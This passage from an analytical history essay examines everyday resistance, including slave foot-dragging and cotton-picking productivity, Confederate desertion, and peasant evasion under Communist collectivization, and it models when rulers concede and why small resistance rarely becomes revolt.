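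Some owners paid for extra effort. The accounts of the Hillyer plantation near Augusta, Georgia, include extensive payments to slaves for cotton.

### The threat of sale

A master could also threaten to sell people, which took much less work than whipping them. Walter Johnson, in *A Nettlesome Classic Turns Twenty-Five* (2001), argued that the slave trade let slaveholders discipline their workers through terror rather than torture. He quoted a planter who boasted in 1838 that he governed his slaves "without the whip" by telling them he would sell them if they misbehaved. Johnson pointed out that slaveholders, who liked to talk about "my family black and white," made the black part of that family work by threatening to break it up.

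The threat of sale made the penalty for misconduct so severe that even a small chance of it could outweigh an hour's rest. Vilet Lester was sold away from North Carolina in 1852, leaving her mother and daughter behind. Five years later she wrote to her former mistress from Georgia, more than three hundred miles away, asking for news of them. Schiller estimates that for every person whom owners and traders moved out of the seaboard states, perhaps two more were moved shorter distances through sale, hire or an owner's relocation. Nearly every slave must have known somebody who had disappeared this way.

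Masters could also carry out the threat of sale at little financial loss, because they received the sale price, whereas crippling a slave reduced the value of their property. The threat was presumably weaker against people who had already lost their families.

The planter may have used the whip despite boasting that he didn't. He was writing to another white man, and Johnson says in the same essay that slaveholders lied about such things. Most planters probably combined whipping with the threat of sale.

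### Why cotton picking became four times faster

If these methods worked well, they should have left slaves little room to hold back. The picking books are the best place to check. For *Biological Innovation and Productivity Growth in the Antebellum Cotton Economy*, Olmstead and Rhode (2008) collected records from 142 plantations, covering 509 crop-years (one plantation's harvest in one year) and containing about 700,000 daily entries for 6,200 slaves. The average amount a slave picked in a day rose about fourfold between 1801 and 1862, or 2.3 percent a year.

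Olmstead and Rhode attribute most of this rise to better cotton plants. The usual upland variety in the eighteenth century, Georgia Green Seed, was hard to pick. Planters later brought in Mexican cotton with larger bolls (the pods that hold the fiber) and bred a series of improved varieties from it. Their earlier draft, *Wait a Cotton Pickin' Minute!* (2007), quotes another scholar's estimate that average daily picking rose from 50 or 60 pounds to between 125 and 150 after one such variety, Petit Gulf, arrived in the late 1820s.

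James Tait's plantation in Alabama provides a more direct comparison. In 1823 Tait set his slaves separate quotas for the old cotton and the new Mexican kind, and on average he expected them to pick 25 percent more of the Mexican. This is good evidence that the plant mattered, because the master, the slaves and the year were the same. But it would take about six successive improvements of that size to quadruple the amount picked. The new varieties can explain the whole rise only if planters kept finding better ones, as Olmstead and Rhode believe they did.

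Baptist accepts their figures but explains them differently. In *The Half Has Never Been Told* (2014), he argues that slaveholders on the cotton frontier combined whipping with ever-rising quotas in a "pushing system" that made people pick faster and faster. He relies heavily on the testimony of former slaves, some of whom described such quotas. He allows that better seeds probably contributed to the increase, but calls torture the ultimate cause.

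Much of the argument has been about Sea Island cotton. Olmstead and Rhode found that picking rates for it didn't rise between 1800 and 1860, although its growers could also whip their slaves. They took this as a sign that improved plants had caused the rise in upland picking rates. Baptist replied that the lowcountry planters who grew Sea Island cotton used the task system, so the two crops differed in labor system as well as seed. The sociologist John Clegg, answering Baptist's post, pointed out that upland planters also gave pickers individual tasks, and that there is little research on how slaves picked Sea Island cotton.

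Another reader of the post thought the comparison supported neither side. Sea Island fiber was so delicate that rough picking could ruin it, and it usually sold for two or three times the price of upland cotton. If that is right, its growers, whatever seed they planted, had the same reason as the Roman vineyard owners not to push people too hard.

Clegg had other objections, and several of them are hard to answer:

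- Slaveholders were already brutal in 1800, so it is unclear why they would have settled for a quarter of what they could get.
- Workers usually learn to do a job faster over months or years, whereas this rise took two generations.
- Sugar planters in Brazil and the Caribbean tortured slaves for centuries without a comparable increase in output.
- Sharecroppers in the early twentieth century picked 25 to 50 percent more per day than slaves had in 1860, using the same simple methods and with nobody whipping them.

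Baptist complained that his critics dismissed former slaves' testimony as "anecdote" while trusting the claims of the people who had enslaved them. Clegg answered that he had used the word to describe Baptist's figures from a single Louisiana plantation, which had picking records for only one year in the 1830s. He agreed that violence was central to slavery and that slaves would have produced less without it. He objected that Baptist had underestimated how violent slavery already was in 1800.

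### Whether quotas could keep rising

Olmstead and Rhode also argue that constantly rising quotas would have made slaves pick less. Economists call this the ratchet effect, and Martin Weitzman worked out the mathematics in 1980. Suppose a worker gains b for each extra pound, either as a reward or by avoiding punishment. The next quota then rises by a fraction λ of the amount by which he beat the old one. If he discounts the future at a rate r per period, he should work harder only until the cost to him of one more pound reaches

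b / (1 + λ/r)

Without a ratchet, λ is zero and the worker responds to the full b. If the quota rises by the whole excess, λ is 1. If he also values tomorrow about 1 percent less than today, r is 0.01 and the incentive falls to b/101, or about 1 percent of what it was. The system Baptist describes gives slaves even less reason to beat a quota, because nobody rewards them for doing so.

This is a good argument against relying on quotas alone, but it is weaker against a master who has a new hand whipped all day to see how fast he can go, because that master tries to force the slave to reveal his speed.

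The few surviving written quotas show little sign of having been steadily raised. Olmstead and Rhode examined thousands of plantation books and found quotas in only a handful. On the Hillyer plantation in 1818, the quotas were large round numbers that stayed the same all season, and pickers reached them on only 6 percent of days. Tait lowered his quotas in 1824 because long rains had damaged the cotton. In 1826 he apparently cut them for ten or eleven people and raised them for two or three.

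Olmstead and Rhode then used picking records to calculate what would have happened if masters had ratcheted everyone's quota. In their mildest version, quotas started afresh each season, and a picker who beat the quota by more than 20 pounds had a 50 percent chance of getting a higher one. Even then, pickers would have fallen short about three days out of four, because the weather and the state of the crop changed so much. A master who punished every shortfall would have whipped most of his workers on most days.

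But the Hillyer quotas show that a master could set targets his slaves nearly always missed, and he presumably didn't whip all of them every evening. Such a quota would have given him an excuse to whip whomever he liked. Masters could also have kept quotas in their heads, so the shortage of written ones is only weak evidence against Baptist. Better plants still seem likelier to explain most of the fourfold rise. Whipping and weighing help explain why slaves picked as much as they did in any given year.

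### The efficiency of gangs and the Barrow diary

An older dispute concerns whether slaves worked more efficiently than free farmers. In *Time on the Cross* (1974), a statistical history of American slavery, Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman argued that they did. Fogel later estimated that slaves in gangs on medium and large plantations were over 70 percent more productive than free farmers or slaves on small plantations. Olmstead and Rhode report that he also estimated total factor productivity (output relative to all the land, labor and capital used) to be 39 percent higher on gang plantations than on free farms. He thought gangs made people work harder each hour, at an assembly-line pace.

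Critics pointed out that these numbers came largely from the 1859 harvest, which was exceptionally good for southern cotton and rather poor for northern farms, and that they depended on how much a woman's work counted relative to a man's. The economic historian Gavin Wright showed that if each adult slave counts as one worker, only the middle-sized plantations of the Southwest keep any advantage. Many scholars had counted a woman as half or two-thirds of a male worker, but Olmstead and Rhode found that women picked slightly more than men before 1840 and only 7 to 11 percent less afterward.

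The picking records raise another doubt about gangs. People didn't pick in gangs, yet they picked more per day on larger plantations. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that a plantation with twice as many pickers got roughly 9 to 13 percent more from each of them. Something besides the gang system must have helped large plantations, perhaps better land or closer record-keeping.

Fogel's 39 percent figure, even if correct, can't show how much slaves held back, because he compared them with free farmers, who could rest when they chose. A slave might have produced more than a free farmer and still much less than he was capable of.

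Fogel and Engerman tried to measure how often masters used the whip by counting whippings in the diary of Bennet Barrow, a Louisiana cotton planter. They found 160 over about two years, or 0.7 per hand per year, and argued that planters relied on rewards more than most people supposed. The historian Herbert Gutman replied in *Slavery and the Numbers Game* (1975) that they had overestimated how many slaves Barrow owned, which made their rate too low. He also thought they should have asked how often slaves saw a whipping. By the same count, someone on Barrow's plantation was whipped every four or five days.

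Gutman's measure is better for judging fear, because people can learn from watching someone else be whipped. Neither measure shows how well whipping worked. If a planter seldom whipped anyone, his slaves may have been too frightened to slow down, or he may have put up with a lot of slow work.

### How much slaves held back

Nobody observed the most that a slave could pick, so the average amount picked could have risen even if slaves kept withholding the same share of what they could pick. For example, if better plants raised the most a slave could pick from 50 pounds to 200, and she withheld a fifth in both periods, the overseer would have recorded 40 pounds and later 160. He would have recorded the same fourfold rise if she had withheld nothing.

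The data limit how much of the rise a decline in foot-dragging could explain. If slaves had withheld half of what they could pick in 1801 and nothing in 1862, the recorded amount would only have doubled. For an end to foot-dragging to explain the whole rise, slaves in 1801 would have to have withheld three-quarters of what they could pick, under masters who weighed their cotton and whipped them.

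Clegg's figures for sharecroppers allow a very rough estimate of the slack that remained. If sharecroppers picked 25 to 50 percent more than slaves had, then slaves in 1860 were picking between two-thirds and four-fifths as much as sharecroppers, and might have been withholding between a fifth and a third of what they could pick. This assumes that other conditions were equal, which they were not. The estimate may be too high because sharecroppers may have had easier cotton to pick, or too low because they may have been working below their own limit.

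One small hint of slack in the plantation records is that slaves who sometimes worked at the cotton gin picked less than others of the same sex and age group. Olmstead and Rhode suggest that gin workers may have had enough status not to feel they had to pick at full speed. Masters may instead have sent their slower pickers to the gin.

Masters lost cotton to resistance, and they also had to pay overseers, buy account books and hunt for runaways. Johnson argued that everyday resistance made the whips, jails, passes and threats necessary. If so, some of the cost of resistance appears in a planter's accounts as spending to prevent more of it.

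### Davis's challenge

These losses bear on David Brion Davis's complaint that histories centered on resistance can't explain why slavery succeeded economically or how a few white men controlled a large plantation.

Slavery could be profitable despite a good deal of resistance. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a slave could produce $200 worth of crops a year but withholds a fifth of that, and that feeding, clothing and supervising him costs $60. His owner still clears $100, though this is over a quarter less than the $140 he would have made without the resistance.

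The rate of return may not reflect the loss either, because buyers pay less for a slave who withholds work. If buyers want 10 percent a year on their money, they will pay $1,000 for this slave instead of the $1,400 they would have paid if he withheld nothing, and they earn 10 percent either way. Slave prices can still rise for decades without any decline in resistance, as long as better cotton plants or new land make each slave's work more valuable. According to Olmstead and Rhode, the real price of a male slave in his prime rose by 1.9 percent a year between 1804 and 1860, while cotton became cheaper.

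Two or three white men could manage a large plantation because they didn't have to watch everyone. They had drivers in the field, weighed the cotton at the end of the day, and could threaten to sell anyone's children or call on armed whites from outside. But they controlled the harvest much better than the smokehouse or the woods at night. A planter could lose hogs all year, never find out who took them, and still make money when he sold his cotton.

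Davis's challenge is therefore a serious problem for historians who think slow work and theft were bringing slavery close to collapse, but much less of one for those who claim only that resistance made slavery less profitable. Masters could have lost a fifth of the crop to resistance every year and still had no reason to free anyone.

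## When many small acts changed policy or broke an army

Slaveholders could put up with slow work and theft as long as the harvest was still profitable. They were less able to absorb losses after 1861, when eleven southern states went to war as the Confederacy against the rest of the United States, known as the Union. The Union had about twice as many people. The Confederacy needed slaves to grow its food and white men to fight, and large numbers of both left.

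### Desertion from the Confederate army

Scott's main example of small acts helping to bring down a government is desertion and draft evasion in the Confederacy. He took it from the historian Armstead Robinson, who estimated that as many as 250,000 white southerners deserted or avoided conscription altogether. Many were hill-country farmers with little stake in slavery, who complained of "a rich man's war and a poor man's fight." They had grounds for the complaint, because the draft law let a planter with at least twenty slaves keep one white man, usually an overseer, out of the army.

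Robinson's total is hard to check because it includes men who never enlisted. Weitz's *Desertion, Cowardice and Punishment* gives an official figure for desertion alone of slightly over 103,000, out of the 800,000 to 1.2 million men who served. Even that figure is uncertain. North Carolina's official share was 23,000, but NCpedia's *Civil War Desertion* reports that one historian went back to the service records and found about 14,000.

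The Union army lost a similar proportion of its men to desertion. Estimates range from one in ten to one in seven, compared with one in nine for the Confederates. The desertion rate therefore can't by itself explain why the Confederacy lost. But the Union could replace its deserters much more easily. By April 1862 the Confederacy was already drafting men and had extended one-year enlistments to three years.

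The timing of absences also mattered. More than 7,000 men were missing when Robert E. Lee's army invaded Maryland in September 1862, and some came back once the fighting was over. Lee fought the battle of Antietam that month with roughly 40,000 men. Scott, following Robinson, calls the poor farmers' refusal to serve decisive at Antietam. Another 7,000 men would have helped Lee, but the Union army outnumbered his by about two to one, so they may not have changed the result.

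Desertion created further shortages. Deserters often took their weapons with them, and state governors resisted sending more recruits because they wanted men at home to hunt deserters. Soldiers' families ran short of labor and of salt to preserve meat, and women wrote to the army describing the hardship. The risk of formal execution was low. Weitz puts the number of executions at under 400 in either army, or fewer than one for every 250 recorded Confederate deserters, although Home Guards shot others without trial.

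The main rival explanation is that Union victories caused much of the desertion. From 1862 the Union offered to let Confederate deserters swear allegiance and go home, with transport as far south as its armies had reached. Over 30,000 men had accepted by 1865. The offer was of little use to a soldier from the Deep South until Union troops were near his home. In Georgia, according to the New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Desertion during the Civil War*, the largest wave of desertion came in late 1863 and 1864, around the time of General William T. Sherman's advance on Atlanta. Poor Georgians had been complaining about the draft well before then.

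Robinson, in *Bitter Fruits of Bondage*, argued that class conflict had undermined the Confederacy and that the Union's advantages in men and industry were not decisive. According to a review by Roark (2005), Robinson offered an epitaph for the Confederacy, "Died of Class Conflict." Colleagues assembled the book after Robinson's death in 1995 and published it in 2005. A historian's blog post, *Bitter Fruits of Bondage by Armstead Robinson*, calls the argument a product of the 1980s and maintains that the overwhelming majority of white southerners backed the war despite their grumbling.

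The Confederacy could have had majority support and still run out of soldiers, because even a minority of them deserting could leave its lines too thin. But I would not separate desertion from Union military force as sharply as Robinson did, because defeat made desertion safer and more tempting, and desertion made further defeat more likely.

### The slaves' general strike

Confederates had expected slavery to be an advantage. Du Bois's *Black Reconstruction in America* quotes an Alabama newspaper, which calculated in 1861 that the South could put 600,000 white men in the field without harming its economy because slaves would keep working undisturbed.

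That May, three slaves who had been working on Confederate fortifications walked into Fortress Monroe, a Union post in Virginia. General Benjamin Butler put them to work and refused to send them back. Eight more people came on May 26 and forty-seven the next day. By the end of July there were nine hundred.

Du Bois called the slaves' flight to the Union army a general strike. At first, he wrote, most slaves waited to see where their interests lay. They had good reason to wait, because several Union commanders were returning runaways to their owners. Once it became clear that the army would not send them back, slaves fled to it wherever it came within reach. He estimated that perhaps half a million people took part directly, of whom about 200,000 became soldiers and 300,000 worked as laborers, servants and spies.

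Each of these people changed the balance by two, because the Confederacy lost a worker and the Union gained one. If each side has a hundred workers and ten leave one side for the other, the gap becomes twenty. Abraham Lincoln made the same point about Black soldiers, and said the Union could not have won without them.

The term "general strike" still overstates what happened, since by Du Bois's own count three and a half million slaves remained on the plantations. The essay *DuBois's "General Strike"* suggests that he underestimated the disruption on plantations the army never entered. It accepts his central claim that the transfer of labor was indispensable to Union victory, but adds that the North also won for other reasons.

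The essay is more critical of Du Bois's account of Union policy, in which fugitives forced emancipation on a North that meant to leave slavery alone. Antislavery politicians had predicted for decades that slaves would flee to an invading army, and in August 1861 Congress passed a law under which masters forfeited any slaves they used to support the rebellion. The slaves' flight worked so well partly because the party in power in Washington wanted to make use of it.

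Historians largely ignored Du Bois's thesis for decades. Guy Emerson Mount traces its later reception in *When Slaves Go on Strike*, an essay for the African American Intellectual History Society, and thinks Du Bois eventually won the argument. The turning point was *Slaves No More* (1992), which used extensive archival evidence to present slaves as the "prime movers" in their own liberation. James McPherson objected in 1995 that slaves had played an important part but perhaps not the pivotal one, and Eric Foner was also cautious. HistoryNet calls Du Bois's claim about Union victory overstated but compelling. So historians widely agree that slaves helped to win the war and end slavery, but still disagree about how much credit they should get relative to the armies and politicians.

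I think the armies were necessary. Slaves had been running away for generations, and Du Bois stressed that they used the same method during the war. But a runaway in Mississippi might now reach safety after walking for a day or two, instead of having to cross several slave states.

Runaways may also have helped bring the war about. Gordon (1928), in *The Struggle of the Negro Slaves for Physical Freedom*, argued that they provoked the Fugitive Slave Law of 1850, which gave abolitionists a constant grievance. If he was right, a fairly small number of runaways did more political damage than a much larger number of slow workers. A master could deal with slow work on his own plantation, but he needed people in Pennsylvania to cooperate if he wanted to recover someone who had escaped there.

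### Missing land in Hungary

Governments that weren't losing a war have also had to deal with quiet resistance, especially when they depended on peasants for food. Hungary's Communist government wanted to build heavy industry quickly. *Kampányok a falusi térben az ötvenes évek elején* (Magyar, 1986), a study of rural campaigns in the early 1950s, shows that planned investment under the first five-year plan rose from 35 billion forints in April 1949 to 85 billion in 1951, while agriculture's share of investment fell from 17.5 percent to under 11. Hungarian Review's *Communist Agricultural Policy and the First Wave of Collectivisation in Hungary* (2019) argues that the party could not have found the people and materials for this program without taking control of the countryside.

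Peasants had to deliver fixed amounts of their crops at prices the state set. Scott's account of how they evaded these deliveries follows István Rév's *The Advantages of Being Atomized* (1987). Whenever land changed hands, for example through inheritance or confiscation, a little of it disappeared from the records. By 1954 about 1.3 million acres of arable land, roughly a tenth of the country's total, had gone missing this way. Peasants also forged birth certificates to qualify for the lower quotas given to people over 65, hid sheep in wells, slaughtered pigs at night and kept chickens under the bed.

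Local officials often went along with the underreporting of land because they had delivery targets of their own. If a village registered only 900 of its 1,000 acres, its target fell by a tenth, which helped the farmers and made the official in charge more likely to meet it.

This was a dangerous way to save grain. Scott reports that by 1953 the authorities had sent more than a fifth of the village population to prison or internment camps. Yet deliveries kept falling, and 1954 was the worst year. Rév concluded that peasant resistance was the main cause of the liberalization that followed, and that later reforms mostly legalized what peasants were already doing.

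Magyar's tax figures don't fit this very well. With 1949 set at 100, peasants' taxes in cash and goods reached 326 in 1952, dropped to 240 in 1953, then rose to 280 in 1954 and 326 again in 1955. Taxes fell before the worst delivery year and were back at their 1952 level soon after it.

Events in Moscow and Budapest explain the timing of the tax changes better than peasant resistance does. Stalin died in March 1953, and that summer the new Soviet leaders pushed Hungary to change course under a new prime minister, Imre Nagy. Nagy's rivals removed him in April 1955. Peasants resisted throughout, so their resistance can't explain why taxes fell and then rose again, though it does help explain why Nagy's side had an argument to make.

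Deliveries ended only with the uprising of 1956. Essig quotes a Columbia University interview that lists "Abolish crop deliveries!" among the demands of the time. The government that Soviet troops then installed did not bring deliveries back, but within five years it had forced most Hungarian peasants into collective farms. Ö. Kovács's *The Forced Collectivization of Agriculture in Hungary in the Years 1948–1961* describes the whole process as the liquidation of traditional peasant society.

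### Who ended collective farming in Vietnam and China

The evidence from Vietnam is better, largely because the political scientist Benedict Kerkvliet studied the case for more than a decade. North Vietnam began collectivizing its farms in the 1950s. Households pooled their land and animals and worked in teams for points, which the collective converted into rice.

Kerkvliet (2001) found in *An Approach for Analysing State-Society Relations in Vietnam* that villagers rarely protested openly. Opposing collectives meant opposing the state, and during the war with the United States it could also look unpatriotic. Villagers instead turned up late for work and made excuses to leave early. People who transplanted rice earned points for each bunch of seedlings, so they made the bunches smaller. Some harvesters cut one stalk at a time rather than a handful.

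Much of this may have been ordinary free-riding rather than opposition to collective farming. In a collective of a hundred equal workers, someone who grows an extra hundred kilos of rice takes home one kilo, but would keep all hundred on a private plot. Kerkvliet reports that the small household plots yielded at least twice as much for their size as the collective fields.

So villagers enlarged their plots. The rules set aside 5 percent of a collective's land for household plots, but by the mid or late 1970s households may have been farming 7 to 13 percent. At twice the collective's yield, plots covering a tenth of the land would produce about 18 percent of the crop. By then at least 150,000 hectares of collective land was also unplanted because nobody was keen to farm it.

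The clearest evidence of what villagers wanted is an arrangement they called "sneaky contracts," in which a collective quietly handed fields to individual households. Each household gave the collective an agreed amount of the harvest and kept the rest. Villagers who took these contracts were seeking a reason to work harder, whereas lazy workers might have preferred the collective's low standards.

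Local officials often ignored the contracts, and some encouraged them because output rose. Authorities in Vinh Phuc province approved a limited version in 1966. Villagers soon went well past the limits, and some handed over nothing, so the national government reprimanded the province and stopped the experiment, though the contracts later gradually returned.

National policy began to move toward household farming in 1979 and moved further during the 1980s. By the early 1990s, households were doing nearly all the farming. Kerkvliet's earlier article *Village-State Relations in Vietnam* (1995) compares the scale of this change to that of the original collectivization, though households received only the right to use the land for a number of years.

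Some scholars credit debates within the Communist Party, or events in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe during the 1980s. The foreign events came too late to explain sneaky contracts in the 1960s or the shift of 1979. Party debates clearly mattered, as Kerkvliet acknowledged in 2001 when he argued that failing collectives strengthened the officials who already doubted them. The claim on the jacket of Kerkvliet (2005), *The Power of Everyday Politics*, is stronger: "national policy merely followed" the villagers. I prefer the earlier version because of the Vinh Phuc episode. Villagers there were just as ready to abandon collective farming in 1966, but the leadership wasn't, and the leadership prevailed for the time being.

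China's record is similar but began more violently. The Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's attempt to industrialize and collectivize rapidly, caused a famine after 1958. Scott, writing in 1989, put the deaths at 10 to 20 million, and most later estimates are higher. Afterward, he argues, peasants and their team leaders hid as much grain as they could. They underreported land and yields, exaggerated losses to theft and spoilage, and used time meant for collective work to do their own. One villager explained that if the team leader reported income too honestly, the team would face higher demands the next year.

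Scott writes that by 1978 the state could not extract more grain without risking serious disorder. Population was growing, yields were sluggish and people were eating no better than before. Deng Xiaoping's government then began the reforms that returned farming to households. Scott thinks many of these reforms simply legalized what peasants and local officials had been doing for years.

Raymond, Selden and Zhou (2000), in *The Power of the Strong*, argue against the top-down account that they say most scholars have given. They compare China with Vietnam and conclude that rural resistance eventually made collective farming economically and politically unsustainable for both states. But they add that this resistance succeeded under "politically fortuitous conditions," and that resistance can change a society when it divides the people in charge.

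Resistance alone can't explain why the change came in 1978, because by Scott's account peasants had already been resisting for nearly two decades. Mao had shut down household contracts in 1962, when farmers in Anhui province were using them to recover from the famine, and he died in 1976. But Deng's government did not start with a plan to break up the collectives. The party's leaders still officially prohibited household contracts in December 1978, while farmers in Anhui were already making them again under a sympathetic provincial leader. It seems most likely that peasants made the old system fail and showed what could replace it, and that the change of leaders determined when they were allowed to adopt the replacement openly.

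### The Soviet countryside, 1929–33

The Bolsheviks knew what unorganized resistance could do because they had benefited from it. In the summer of 1917, Russian soldiers deserted the front in huge numbers while peasants seized land at home. Few of them intended a revolution, but they helped destroy the army that might have prevented one.

Four years later peasants were fighting the Bolsheviks' own grain seizures by hiding crops and revolting openly. Lenin gave way with his New Economic Policy, which replaced the seizures with a tax and let peasants sell whatever remained after paying it.

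By the end of the decade the state was short of grain again. Peasants hid grain, sold it privately or destroyed it, and slaughtered their livestock, often to keep the animals out of the new collective farms. This time Stalin collectivized the whole countryside by force. The authorities executed or deported those who resisted and seized grain even where people had nothing else to eat. Scott put the deaths at ten million and considered that figure conservative. Historians who have since used the Soviet archives mostly put the famine's death toll lower, at between five and nine million.

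When the novelist Mikhail Sholokhov wrote to Stalin about the brutality and hunger in his district, Stalin answered that the grain growers there were waging a "quiet" war against Soviet power. Scott describes the same conduct in Hungary and China, but Stalin's letter is poor evidence of how much of it there was, because he had taken the grain and needed someone to blame for the hunger, much as overseers blamed slaves for bad crops.

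Production collapsed, but the state controlled more of what remained. For example, if officials collect 15 tons from a harvest of 100, the villages keep 85. If they use enough force to collect 25 tons from a harvest of 70, the state has 10 more tons to feed the cities, but the villages keep only 45. A ruler who cares only about how much the state collects will think the policy worked. One Soviet official said it had taken a famine "to show them who is master here."

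Peasants went on resisting inside the collective farms by working slowly and saving their effort for their private plots. Soviet agriculture was still performing badly when Scott wrote in 1989, but the peasants' resistance had not made the state give up collective farming.

### When a ruler gives way

A ruler who is losing something to quiet resistance can tolerate the loss, make a concession or use more force. Call the yearly loss R and the yearly cost of a concession that would end it C. Force costs E a year and recovers a fraction s of the loss. The ruler then faces these costs:

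- **Toleration:** R
- **Concession:** C
- **Force:** E + (1 − s)R

The concession is attractive only if its cost, C, is less than both the loss from resistance, R, and the cost of force plus the loss that force fails to recover. Suppose R is 20. If the concession costs 5, and force costs 10 and recovers a quarter of the loss, the ruler loses 20 by tolerating the resistance, 5 by conceding or 25 by using force, so he should concede. If the concession costs 15, and force costs 5 and recovers three-quarters of the loss, the totals are 20, 15 and 10, and he will probably send in troops. For an American slaveholder before the Civil War, C was the value of everything his slaves produced for him, so he put up with the losses or hired another overseer.

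R grows when many people withhold the same scarce thing, and when the ruler needs it urgently because of an enemy or an empty treasury. If a million people each withhold something different, they may only be a nuisance. Local officials who connive with the resisters reduce s, because the ruler relies on those officials to find the grain. He can send outsiders instead, but this raises E.

| Case | What ran short | Why the ruler needed it | What local officials did | How the ruler responded |
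|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confederacy, 1862–65 | Soldiers and farm labor | An invading army | Some governors kept men at home | Tried force and lost the war |
| Hungary, 1949–56 | Grain and livestock | An ambitious industrial plan | Accepted false land records | Used force, eased off in 1953, raised taxes again, then ended deliveries |
| China, 1960s–80s | Grain | A growing population and little surplus to invest | Helped to underreport crops | Held out under Mao, then allowed household farming |
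| Vietnam, 1960s–80s | Effort on collective fields | Output falling behind the country's needs | Permitted secret contracts | Stopped some contracts, then legalized household farming |
| Soviet Union, 1929–33 | Grain | Cities and new industry to feed | Some defended the peasants | Replaced those officials and seized the grain |

The Soviet case shows that widespread small acts of resistance do not always force a ruler to bargain. Peasants there struck at something the state badly needed, and some officials took their side. These conditions made resistance effective elsewhere, but they made Stalin more determined to break it. His case differed because he had little to lose by using force. He had no strong rival by 1929, he could send loyal party workers from the cities, and he gave little weight to peasant deaths. Lenin, by contrast, had just come through a civil war in 1921 and was facing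 revolts he could barely contain.

This explanation can easily become circular, because if we decide that a ruler had too much to lose by using force whenever he conceded, we will never find a counterexample. We need signs of what he had to lose that were visible beforehand, such as an enemy army, a divided leadership or, as with the Malaysian tithe, an election. By that standard the Confederacy and the Soviet Union are fairly clear cases. China is less so, since it would have been hard to tell in 1975 how much force Mao's successors would be willing to use. Historians also noticed these cases because something dramatic happened, and nobody has counted the villages where people hid grain for thirty years and policy stayed the same.

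Of the five governments, only the Confederacy fell during these struggles to an enemy that then abolished the system people were resisting. The others kept their ruling parties, and in China and Vietnam the concession may have helped the party survive, because farmers grew more food once they could keep more of it. Villagers in both countries had won the right to farm their own fields, but they could not vote out their governments, and Raymond and colleagues cautioned in 2000 that they still had no secure way to take part in political decisions.

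## Why everyday resistance rarely became overthrow

In August 1831 Nat Turner and several dozen other slaves killed about fifty-five white people in Southampton County, Virginia. Militia broke up the rebellion within two days. No slave revolt in United States history killed more whites, yet fewer than a hundred of the country's two million slaves took part. Most of the others had similar grievances, and a great many of them must have been working slowly or taking food that summer.

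The historian Eugene Genovese thought that small acts of resistance had made revolt less likely, as he explained in *Roll, Jordan, Roll* (1974), his history of slave life. Other scholars have pointed to what an individual rebel could expect to gain, to the masters' guns, or to how little most resisters were asking for.

### What one person gains by joining

A slave who rests for an hour benefits whatever anyone else does, but a rebel gains his freedom only if the revolt wins, which requires many people to join. Suppose, for illustration, that 500 rebels have a 10 percent chance of winning and that one more would raise it to 10.02 percent. A victory would also free the slaves who stayed at home, so joining adds only 0.02 percentage points to a man's own chance of freedom and exposes him to about a 90 percent chance of death.

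This calculation can't be the whole explanation, because it implies that nobody would ever revolt. People also fight for revenge or out of loyalty to friends, and Turner believed that God had chosen him. Staying at home wasn't entirely safe either, since militiamen and mobs killed dozens of Black people after Turner's rebellion, many of whom had taken no part in it.

The example also treats the number of rebels as fixed, but in practice each new rebel makes joining safer for the next. Mark Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, worked out the consequences by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must already be acting before that person will join in. He imagined a hundred people in a square where a riot might start, one at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person at 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person at 1. Those two bring in the person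 at 2, and eventually all hundred are rioting.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51, but the riot stops at one rioter because nobody is willing to be the second. Granovetter thought newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the two crowds are almost identical.

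The general rule is that if r(t) people are acting at one moment, the number acting at the next is

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

where F(x) is the number of people whose thresholds are x or lower. The process stops when F(r) = r. In the altered crowd, one person is acting and only one person has a threshold of 1 or lower, so nothing more happens.

A person's threshold for taking part, meaning the number of others who must act first, can differ from one act to another. Suppose all of a hundred slaves will work slowly whatever the others do. Three would also start a revolt alone, but the other ninety-seven would join only if at least ten people were already fighting. All hundred would then work slowly while at most three revolted, even if most of them would have welcomed a successful revolt.

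Granovetter's crowd is so sensitive partly because everyone in it follows his threshold exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated crowds of a hundred people whose thresholds averaged 25. With exact thresholds, a quarter of the crowds reached nearly full participation and the rest failed to. They then made each person's behavior slightly random, so that the chance of acting was

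1 / (1 + e^(0.2(T − L)))

where T is the person's threshold and L is the percentage already acting. In Granovetter's altered crowd, each of the two people at 2 would now have about a 45 percent chance of acting once one person had started. With this much randomness, the simulated crowds moved to full participation within about 25 rounds.

The simulation's result helps explain how a revolt can start when everyone seems too cautious to begin it, but it probably exaggerates the chances of a slave revolt. People in the simulation who act too early can stop in the next round, whereas a slave who attacked an overseer too early was likely to hang. Randomness also helped much less in groups of ten, where outcomes stayed nearly as unpredictable as before, and about a quarter of American slaves lived on farms with fewer than ten slaves.

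### Not knowing who else would join

People in Granovetter's square can count the rioters. The economist Timur Kuran asked what happens when people can't tell what others would do because everyone has a reason to lie. He used the term "preference falsification" for publicly supporting something one privately dislikes, and used the idea to explain why the Iranian revolution and the collapse of Communist rule in Eastern Europe surprised nearly everyone.

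In Kuran's account, people weigh the danger of speaking out against the discomfort of lying, and the danger shrinks as the opposition grows. Neither the ruler nor his opponents can see how large the opposition must be before each person would join it. A quiet country may be stable, or one more protester might be enough to set off a revolution, and it will look much the same in both cases. After a revolution the signs seem obvious, partly because people who had kept quiet now say they were always against the old government.

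Everyday resistance makes it harder for workers to learn how many others share their discontent, because they disguise it. A slave who passed off slow work as stupidity hid his discontent from the overseer, but also from slaves on other plantations who might have been encouraged by it. He would know who shirked or stole on his own farm but could only guess about the next county. Asking was dangerous, since the law restricted his travel and informers had given away both Gabriel's plot in Virginia in 1800 and Denmark Vesey's in Charleston in 1822.

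Scott thought resisters often knew more about each other than this. Hungarian peasants who hid grain had no organization, but they shared a long tradition of evasion and knew they weren't alone. Slaves surely also assumed that people elsewhere were stealing hogs. But knowing that others stole would not have told them much about who would fight, because someone who regularly stole hogs might have had no intention of facing a militia.

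The rumors that preceded the revolts in Saint-Domingue and Jamaica could have reduced slaves' uncertainty about whether others would join them. A slave who heard that the king had already granted freedom or better treatment had reason to think that others had heard it too, and that soldiers might not defend the planters. But the revolts that followed are not strong evidence that this uncertainty had been holding slaves back, because the rumors also made victory seem more likely, which would encourage even someone who didn't care what the others did.

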